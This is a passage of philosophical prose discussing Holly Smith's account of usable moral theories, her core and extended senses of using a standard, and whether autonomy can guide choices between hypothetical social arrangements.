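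In *Making Morality Work* (2018), Holly Smith argues that it matters whether people can use a moral theory, but that a theory can be true even if they can't. She proposes combining an account of what makes acts right with simpler rules for people who don't know enough to apply that account directly. One such rule, meant to protect autonomy, might allow officials to take over a decision only if people can later reclaim it. A citizen can often tell whether officials are following that rule without knowing how much autonomy her society has.

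Smith also distinguishes two senses in which a person can use a standard. In the core sense, she can use it if she could derive a choice from it and her beliefs, even if some of them are false. In the extended sense, she must also do what the standard really requires. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend's train and wrongly believes that it arrives at six. He can use the rule "keep your promises" in the core sense, because it leads him to go to the station at six, but not in the extended sense, because his friend arrived at five.

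In the core sense, the speaker can use autonomy to choose between A and B, because she believes that people in B make far fewer of their own decisions and doesn't need a general criterion to believe that. The practical objection is therefore wrong about this choice. Whether she can use autonomy in the extended sense depends on whether she is right about B, but her critic has the same problem with satisfaction, since the people in B may be less contented than he expects. If she had to choose between two worlds in which people share their memories and moods, she might have no idea which had more autonomy. In that case she couldn't use the value even in the core sense, and the objection would succeed.

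Advice to reject B still guides the voters, even if it leaves them to choose between A and C. Fire regulations guide architects in much the same way. They rule out designs with too few emergency exits and leave the architect to choose among the many that have enough.
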